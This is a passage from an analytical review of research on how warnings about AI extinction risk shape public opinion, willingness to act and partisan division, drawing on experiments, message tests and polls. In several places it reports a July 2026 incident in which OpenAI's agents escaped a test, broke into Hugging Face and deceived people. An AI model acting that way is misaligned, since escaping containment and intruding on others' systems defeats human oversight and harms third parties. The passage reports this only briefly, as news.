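Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper isn't from a neutral party. But the paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might do little to prevent extinction, so a team with one budget may have to choose between the two goals.

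At least one prominent supporter of the argument has also abandoned it. When the Zurich results came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In his view, advocates of AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's policy work, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

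### Whether existential risk crowded out other work

The evidence on funding and research is observational, because nobody can randomly assign foundations to hear about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 review of policies, online searches and grants. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk camp, compared the months before and after the warnings of spring 2023.

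Searches for prominent AI ethics advocates and organisations were mostly at least as common afterwards as before. In a statistical model meant to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally, interest in existential risk had little effect on searches for most topics. Searches about copyright, however, were slightly less common when interest in existential risk was high. The model assumed that nothing else affected both kinds of interest, which its author admitted was unrealistic.

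Grants for work on present harms didn't stop either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, though, so this one may have been under consideration before the warnings. The review is good evidence against an immediate collapse in funding but provides little information about the years since.

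In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Because the conferences grew, the annual number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. This contradicts the crudest version of the distraction argument, in which attention to safety makes ethics research shrink. But outside the three specialist ethics conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, so safety may have taken some of the space that ethics would otherwise have had at the largest conferences.

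Silva concludes more harshly that AI safety has become the dominant way of assessing AI while ignoring harm to Black people. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. This is partly because Silva classed most work on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. Silva acknowledges this, and also checked the words that papers in every category use for racial harm. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in terms of safety.

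However, the growth in safety papers is a poor measure of attention to extinction risk. Nearly three-quarters of them are about interpreting how models work internally, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 are about deception by AI, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling AI that resists oversight. Companies need much of the other work to sell a reliable chatbot, so it would probably have grown even if nobody had warned of extinction.

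### Longer articles and human-like wording

Longer texts can move opinion further than headlines. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read a matching article on its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

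Participants then rated AI's likely effects on a seven-point scale. The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the one on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on risks also reduced support for developing AI and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article on benefits didn't make regulation seem less important. Trust in science fell slightly among people who had read about the risks.

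The article on risks covered harms such as surveillance and students no longer learning to write, so the experiment was closer to a test of concrete-harm framing than of apocalyptic framing. The estimated effects may also be somewhat too large, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. This leaves the two article groups with readers who are, on average, more patient than the control group, which partly undoes the random assignment.

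A single sentence about catastrophe has a much smaller effect. In an earlier American experiment, some participants read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", along with other dangers. Support for developing AI was 55% among them and 58% among people who read no message.

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna tested full articles about catastrophe on 1,200 Americans. One group read a frightening article, another read a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, and a third read one that moved from fear to hope. A fourth group was the control. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference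 between them, and readers found the frightening one less credible. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences.

Critics of AI hype often object to its wording as well as its content. They think anthropomorphic language, which describes AI systems as thinking or deciding, makes the systems seem more capable or frightening than they are. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems. Half of the main texts used anthropomorphic language. For instance, the anthropomorphic version of one passage said that nobody fully understands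 how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, to distinguish evidence that wording makes no difference from a lack of evidence. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, and were inconclusive on the other. People who warn about AI can probably say that a model "wants" something without frightening readers much more than a drier verb would, at least in one sitting.

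Wording may matter more for trust. Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in Germany in which 862 people read a news-style article about AI. Articles that stressed progress produced more trust in AI than those that stressed risk, and machine-like wording increased trust further.

Hou and colleagues also had 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society clearly more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI, even though this fear is much closer to the subject of catastrophic warnings.

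The evidence for this group is weaker than the evidence from the comparison of wording. Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers before and after reading, rather than comparing them with the answers of people who had read something neutral. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two rounds, so the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers whatever people had read. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so the change in answers to it is more convincing.

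### What the Harvard survey can't establish

The problem is worse without a comparison group. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

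People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from 40–60% to the next range up. The shift in the median makes the change look bigger than it was, since the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

Soares' arguments may well have caused the rise, but the survey can't separate their effect from that of everything else that happened that evening. Kestin raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, the audience asked questions, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey was anonymous, which would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. Kestin and Soares calculated that their data were 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting explanation than if people had been equally likely to move up or down. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but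 it doesn't identify the cause.

The 89 people were also only about half of the audience of roughly 180. Another 40 answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the published rise is too large. Even before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who choose to attend an evening talk about extinction may respond to the arguments differently from those who don't.

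Newcomers to the subject seemed to change their minds most. Of the 15 people who said they had known only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Perhaps the arguments work best on people who haven't heard them. But respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event, so those surprised by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much.

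Kestin and Soares could fix much of this cheaply by randomly assigning half of the people who register for a talk to complete the second survey without attending. Without a control group, before-and-after studies can produce large changes that are hard to interpret. *AI x-risk in the news*, for example, reported that concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from The Economist. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks by 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The questions and materials differed, but some of that gap probably comes from the lack of a control group in the first study.

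### One exposure, measured within minutes

None of the papers on these experiments reports a follow-up survey a week or a month later, so the rise of 0.28 points could have vanished by the next morning. If people saw similar headlines every day for a year, the effect could build up, or they could get used to the headlines and stop reacting.

The control groups weren't new to the subject either. When the first Zurich experiment began in February 2024, the pause letter and the extinction statement had been in the news for most of a year. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, not of all the warnings since 2023. If the most easily alarmed people were already alarmed, the measured effect underestimates the warnings' total effect.

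Other features of the experiments could make the estimate too high. Participants were paid to read and nobody argued back, whereas most people can scroll past a headline. A set of rewritten headlines can't reproduce a campaign in which colleagues endorse a warning, as Anthropic staff did with Coxon's, or people first hear about an AI break-in and then hear someone explain what it means. Even a lasting change in belief might not lead to action, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced sustained mobilisation.

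A better test would send a random half of a large panel one warning a week for three months, send the other half unrelated news, and question everyone again a month after the last message. It could also include replies from critics and report the results by party.

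## Message tests of what makes people willing to act

People can believe a warning about AI without acting on it. After Nate Soares' talk at Harvard, 96% of those who answered the second survey agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. That figure doesn't measure whether any of them later took action, such as writing to a senator.

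People can also reject a call to action without denying the danger. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement and why. About 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% wrote that other problems were more important, often naming climate change, while 23% wrote that AI would not cause extinction, 22% that it was not a threat yet, and 3% that the idea was science fiction. A more frightening account of extinction might not persuade people whose main objection is that other problems are more important.

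Three organisations have since tested messages to learn what makes people willing to act. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, had Americans choose between short messages. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in Britain. Engagious, an American research firm, played scripts to focus groups.

### How the Seismic Foundation compared 18 messages

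Trippenbach and colleagues report the Seismic test in their paper arguing for concrete-harm framing. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

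The survey used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw 15 screens, each showing four of the 18 messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen. Each person therefore saw any given message about three times, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the survey. People who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to nearly all of them, and MaxDiff prevents that by making them choose.

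The simplest score for a message is (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown. The counts in this example are invented.

| Message about | Times shown | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,500 | 1,225 | 525 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 3,500 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Extinction | 3,500 | 525 | 1,225 | −0.20 |

Scores can range from −1, for a message that everyone always chose as worst, to +1, for one that everyone always chose as best. Every screen produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. Unless all the messages tie, some will have negative scores, however persuasive they are.

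In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

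### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose four messages would persuade 30, 28, 26 and 24 of every 100 readers to sign a petition. A MaxDiff survey could rank them in that order, even though the last would be nearly as effective as the first. The ranking could be the same if the numbers were 30, 10, 5 and 1. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to count signatures and include a group that saw no message.

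There is some evidence that messages about catastrophe persuade people when no other messages compete with them. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. The whole exercise took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 81% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

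Those percentages are probably much too high. Wilson had no comparison group, and a fifth of the participants were friends and family who volunteered. The question also offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". A story about humans gradually losing control did best of the four texts, but each text had only about 25 readers, so its lead could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which did have a control group, are better evidence that extinction messages raise concern, though modestly.

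The Seismic ranking also depends on the sentences used to represent each theme. One mental health message, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero. Existential risk also had only three messages, and better-written ones might have done better.

The therapist message's poor result is a little surprising, because personal stories can be effective. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable victims raised it more than those built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Perhaps a story needs more than a line or two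 to work. The two studies also measured different things, and a person can find a story upsetting without finding it a compelling reason to contact a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking by how tangible the harms are. That fits jobs and children, but it fits the middle of the ranking less well. Inequality and mental health are harms that people can see around them, yet they scored below weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk by any definition. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised the weapons scores at the time. Even so, the test found that Americans rated messages about extinction poorly, not that they rated all messages about catastrophe poorly.

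The test's biggest limitation is that it didn't measure whether respondents acted on the messages they chose as compelling. Seismic's own focus groups give reason to doubt that choosing a message leads to acting on it. People in them cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or otherwise protect their position. The top-ranked theme could therefore be rather bad at getting people to write to Congress.

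### The Social Change Lab's British trial

A randomised trial can measure the effect of each message without showing it alongside the others. The Social Change Lab's preregistered trial, from March 2026, included 3,467 British adults. Its design goes back to *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a funding pitch on Manifund, a website where donors fund research and charitable projects. The lab proposed to give separate groups messages about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and to measure both what people intended to do and what they did, for instance whether they signed a petition. It planned for eight conditions and about 1,600 participants, roughly half the number in the finished trial.

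*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms, reports that extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and harms to relationships 38.

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the most effective theme to 100 and measured the rest against it, so extinction's 14 almost certainly does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading about environmental harms raised the share of people who signed a petition by 7 percentage points, and reading about extinction raised it by 1 point. On an index of that kind, extinction would score 14. It would also score 14 if the increases were 0.7 points and 0.1 points, in which case no theme would have made much difference. The index shows how the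 themes compare, but not how many extra signatures each one produced, which a campaigner would also want to know.

The trial recorded real behaviour. More than a quarter of the participants signed a petition for AI regulation, which is a lot for a survey. But some of them would presumably have signed without reading any of the messages, and the overall figure doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

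Chance could also explain some of the smaller differences. If the lab kept its eight conditions and divided people evenly, each group had about 430 members. When about a quarter of people sign, a difference between two groups of that size is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least roughly six points. An index that combines several questions may be more precise. The gap between 14 and 100 is probably not due to chance, but it would be unwise to base a campaign on the gap between 38 and 58.

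The essay is also not a neutral or wholly reliable summary. It reports that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had halved in two years, from 67% to 36%. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite Seismic's research, describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the London march of February 2026, mentions new research by the Social Change Lab, probably the same trial. Autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harms ranked highest for willingness to act.

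One plausible reason is that people can win a fight against a data centre, as some local campaigns have. In the essay, the founder similarly concludes that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. It is less clear what an ordinary person in Leeds could do about autonomous weapons, even if the weapons terrify them.

The British trial and the Seismic test used different methods in different countries, and extinction came last in both. That is fairly good evidence that it was a weak message for the average person in late 2025 and early 2026. The results are less consistent for the strongest messages. Jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in Britain. Seismic didn't test environmental harms, which might have beaten jobs. The British index has a score for relationships but none for children, the theme that came second in America.

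News can also change the results. The lab's researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in people's written answers during the peak week of a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Both tests predate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and messages about extinction might do better now that people have heard of AI agents escaping a test.

### Company heads' warnings and a real incident

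Engagious happened to hold focus groups to test messages before and after that news, on 28 and 29 July 2026 and again on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so researchers could see which sentences won them over and which put them off.

The script began with problems people already knew about, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophes and finally to regulation. In July, listeners were told to take catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies building AI, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

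In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering. Participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but now compared them with something that had happened.

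This result is plausible because a listener who distrusts Sam Altman has little reason to accept a warning from him, but can still be alarmed that his company's agents hacked another company. The incident is also direct evidence of what AI agents can do, unlike a chief executive's opinion. However, it showed that they can escape a test and deceive people, which is far from showing that they could kill everyone.

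The evidence for the result is thin. Engagious doesn't state how many people took part. Focus groups usually have around ten members, so each round may have involved only a few dozen people. There was no control group, and the script changed in other ways besides the incident. Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. Two or three weeks of news had also passed between the rounds. Any of these changes, or a slightly more receptive set of participants in August, could have helped.

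Researchers could check the result quite easily by giving a random third of a large sample the executives' warnings, another third the story of the break-in and the rest neither, then comparing conservatives and liberals within each group.

Engagious also found that its July participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, a "kill switch" and stronger controls on exports of AI chips. If this holds more widely, campaigners may be able to win support for laws meant to prevent catastrophe without convincing people that AI could end humanity.

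Both sides cared about the details of the proposals. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, although most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently. Agreeing with a policy in a focus group is easy, and Engagious didn't test whether anyone would still support it if it made a favourite product slower or more expensive.

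Trippenbach and colleagues rely on a similar overlap between policies. They hope that people who get angry about chatbots and children will demand testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit that this may not happen. A campaign about children could end with age limits for chatbots, after which the public would feel that somebody had dealt with the problem. None of the three tests followed people long enough to show which outcome was more likely.

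### The sponsors' interests

All three tests come from organisations that want to help campaigners or sell research to them. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and the co-authors come from Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The team had already argued from psychology and polling that extinction was a poor message, and they present the test as validation of that argument.

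The Social Change Lab promised donors evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately" and consulting support for at least two advocacy organisations. Nine months before the trial, someone from the lab offered its research to "a future AI safety movement" in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). But the lab preregistered the trial, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

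Engagious doesn't name a client. Its summary opens with the finding that there is a "compelling narrative" for safety rules, which a client who favored such rules would hope to hear. Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side and found its arguments weak. But that script included promises of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, and industry lobbyists might have written a better one.

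These interests don't obviously favour the result that messages about extinction do badly, since people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would presumably be glad if the plainest description of it worked best. They do have a reason to prefer that one message clearly beats the others, because advice is hard to sell if all the messages do about equally well. The size of the differences therefore deserves more suspicion than their direction.

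Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company, objects to this kind of message testing. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He worries about organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. His example is a large British study, apparently the Social Change Lab's trial, in which messages about extinction did badly and those about warfare and the environment did better. He also believes that the public already greatly overestimates the environmental damage data centres do.

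Ng has interests too, since he works in AI and wants federal law to override state laws that limit its development. But he is right that a message test measures appeal, not truth. If people overestimate how much water data centres use, a message about water may score well because of that mistake. MIRI, which rarely agrees with Ng, also dislikes messages chosen for their effect and believes that audiences notice. A campaigner who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly talk about jobs first, but it is less honest for someone who cares only about extinction to pretend that the real issue is electricity bills.

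### Committed minorities and officials

Even if extinction is a weak message for the average person, it may be a good way to recruit a few very committed people. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people see a message about jobs, and 500 sign a petition and 2 become regular volunteers. Another 10,000 see a message about extinction, and 200 sign and 10 become regular volunteers. The jobs message gets far more signatures, but an organisation that needs people to run local groups would do better with the extinction message. Ranking messages by their average effect would not show this difference.

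A MaxDiff score can also hide disagreement. A message that 1,000 people choose as best and 1,000 choose as worst scores zero, as does a message that hardly anyone chooses as either. An organiser would probably be much more interested in the divisive message.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise against warning of extinction, though they write in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger led them and others in the AI safety community to act. They suggest that such people are unusual, and they may well be right.

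Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. If the problem is that too few people care a great deal, a message that strongly affects one listener in fifty could be worth more than one that slightly affects everybody. None of the three tests was designed to detect strong effects on so few people.

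Some people do act on extinction warnings. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition asking Congress for binding AI safety laws, had 29,455 signatures in October 2026. That is a respectable number, but Care2 is a petition website, so its audience is used to signing petitions, and there was no matching petition about jobs to compare it with.

The London march of about 300 people is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. It was much bigger than a PauseAI protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people, but PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms. PauseAI UK reports that the two groups were present in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 people came with PauseAI. Transformer found that many marchers were worried about data centres, water or the future of illustration. The turnout therefore overstates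 how many people came because of extinction risk alone. It also suggests that people with very different fears are willing to march together.

ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, talked to British parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. Even *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls such work critical. Nobody knows how many would have agreed after a briefing on jobs, and publicly backing a measure carries much less political risk than voting for it against the party's wishes. But a message that fails in an online survey could still work in a meeting, because a politician can ask the campaigner questions and check the answers with an adviser, whereas Seismic's respondents had only a short message to judge.

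## Political division in polls and experiments

In 2023, 45% of conservative Americans and 42% of liberals worried that AI would end humanity. In September 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. Rising concern among liberals accounted for 19 points of this 20-point swing.

Chance can't plausibly explain a swing that large. If the 2026 poll included about 300 liberals and 350 conservatives, sampling error could easily move the gap between them by seven points but would be very unlikely to move it by seventeen. The one-point fall among conservatives could be due to chance alone.

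Issue polarisation over extinction has therefore grown along with the alarm, which gives some support to the claim that one political side adopts the worry as its own. It grew because liberals became more worried while conservatives' level of worry stayed the same. Conservatives could read about the same escaped agents and resignations as everyone else, so something may have kept their worry from rising.

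Democrats and Republicans also differ on how serious AI's risks are. In the poll YouGov ran for The Economist between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The question covered AI's risks in general. The gap might be smaller if the figures also included people who called the risks somewhat serious.

### When the parties passed each other

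In Pew Research Center polls going back to 2021, Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

The parties converged because Democrats became more concerned and Republicans less so. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. The national figure in 2023 was 52%, so if each party had about the same number of supporters, the Republican figure must have been around 58%. Republicans' concern would then have fallen by about eight points by 2025.

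The parties' similar levels of concern in 2025 may have been temporary, recorded as Democrats went from being less worried than Republicans to being more worried. If so, Democrats had been growing more worried relative to Republicans for up to two years before the events of 2026. Some people instead read the 2025 result as lasting agreement. In February 2026, IP CloseUp's *GOP and Dem Voters are Equally Concerned About A.I* (2026) described the threat from AI as the one thing on which the parties agree.

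Two surveys from October 2025, like Pew's, found little difference between the parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 Americans for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. About 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, and the parties were almost as close on its benefits.

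The other survey, by the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 people how concerned they were about each of 16 possible problems with AI, from fake videos to superintelligence. In *Study Report*, Travis M. found that political leaning did not predict overall concern. More conservative people were slightly less concerned about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16). No correlation between conservatism and concern about the other 14 problems, including superintelligence, was both statistically significant and stronger than 0.15.

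The survey had only 403 participants, so it could have missed a small political difference. Its main statistical model also included three overlapping measures of politics (general, fiscal and social conservatism), which can hide an effect by splitting it among them. But a gap as large as the 17 points found in September 2026 would probably have shown up in the separate results for superintelligence. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet become political.

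By early 2026 a partisan gap had appeared. In a YouGov poll of 2,177 people between 18 February and 1 March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The question didn't name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. But if the gap is mostly about AI, it began before OpenAI's agents escaped in July and before Jacob Coxon resigned in September.

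### Agreement about safety, division over speed and China

Democrats and Republicans still agree on much of what the government should aim for. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, Labow reports, similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. In another September poll of 1,007 likely voters, *Trump and AI* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said safety mattered more to them than innovation. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that majorities across party lines thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

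Democrats and Republicans agree less about the pace of development. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque who had "all the normal concerns" about AI, such as people becoming lazy and losing personal connections, but wasn't bothered by its speed. Someone like her would probably count as worried in a poll that asked about concern but not in one that asked about pace.

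The parties divide further when safety is weighed against other goals. Politico's September poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the public was split, and that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize a lead over countries such as China. The AP-NORC poll also found that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment. People who are equally afraid of AI could therefore disagree about a pause if they differ in how much they fear China.

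| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's risk to society is high (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Concerned that a technology will end humanity (YouGov, February–March 2026) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
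| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The three September gaps range from 7 to 24 points, so a writer can cite a poll from that month to support either "AI unites Americans" or "AI divides Americans".

People who want AI regulated also disagree about who should do it. Tech Brew reported that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were again more doubtful than Republicans about American regulation in February 2026, and called this a reversal. The most likely reason is that a Republican president now runs the government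 that would do the regulating, so Democrats' doubts may have little to do with AI itself.

### Which party people trust on AI

Voters can take cues from their party only if they know its position, and in 2026 many didn't. Five polls asked which party would handle AI better.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 57% |
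| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | – |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 39% trusted neither |
| Navigator, October | 32% | 23% | 44%, including people who were unsure |

The first result comes from The Washington Times (2026), the second from Fox News (2026) and the third from *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). The results differ mostly because some polls made it easier to avoid choosing a party. Each party got at least 40% when most people picked one, but no more than a third when "neither" was an easy answer.

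The New York Times result drew attention because AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led, but their two-point lead was well within the margin of error. Days later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage in a survey of 1,074 likely voters. Despite these headlines, probably neither party owns the issue. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), 44% trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party was the better one on AI.

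Responses to the New York Times poll differed by age much more than the overall result suggests. Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

### An experiment with political speeches in three countries

Polls can't show whether political talk about AI divides people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. They collected responses between 10 October and 4 November 2024, when the main parties in all three countries hardly mentioned AI in their programmes or on Facebook.

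The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician with no party, or no speech. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted that they would destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technologies and to protect workers. All three speeches were about work and the economy, and none mentioned extinction or loss of control.

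Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation and gave their reasons. They could also choose to sign one of three real petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition (17% the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one).

The table shows how many percentage points each speech added or subtracted, compared with no speech. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

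| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6* | +4.0* | +6.7* |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9* | +5.5* | +12.1* |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0* | −3.5* | +0.8 |
| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4* | −0.9 |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3* | −1.4 | +0.9 |

The speeches changed what people wanted from politicians, mostly in the expected direction. But the optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign a petition, and the pessimistic one made no detectable difference. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which is true only of the first two speeches. The pessimistic speech is the closest of the three to a warning, so the experiment doesn't show that alarm makes people more or less likely to act,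 even when it makes them want new policies.

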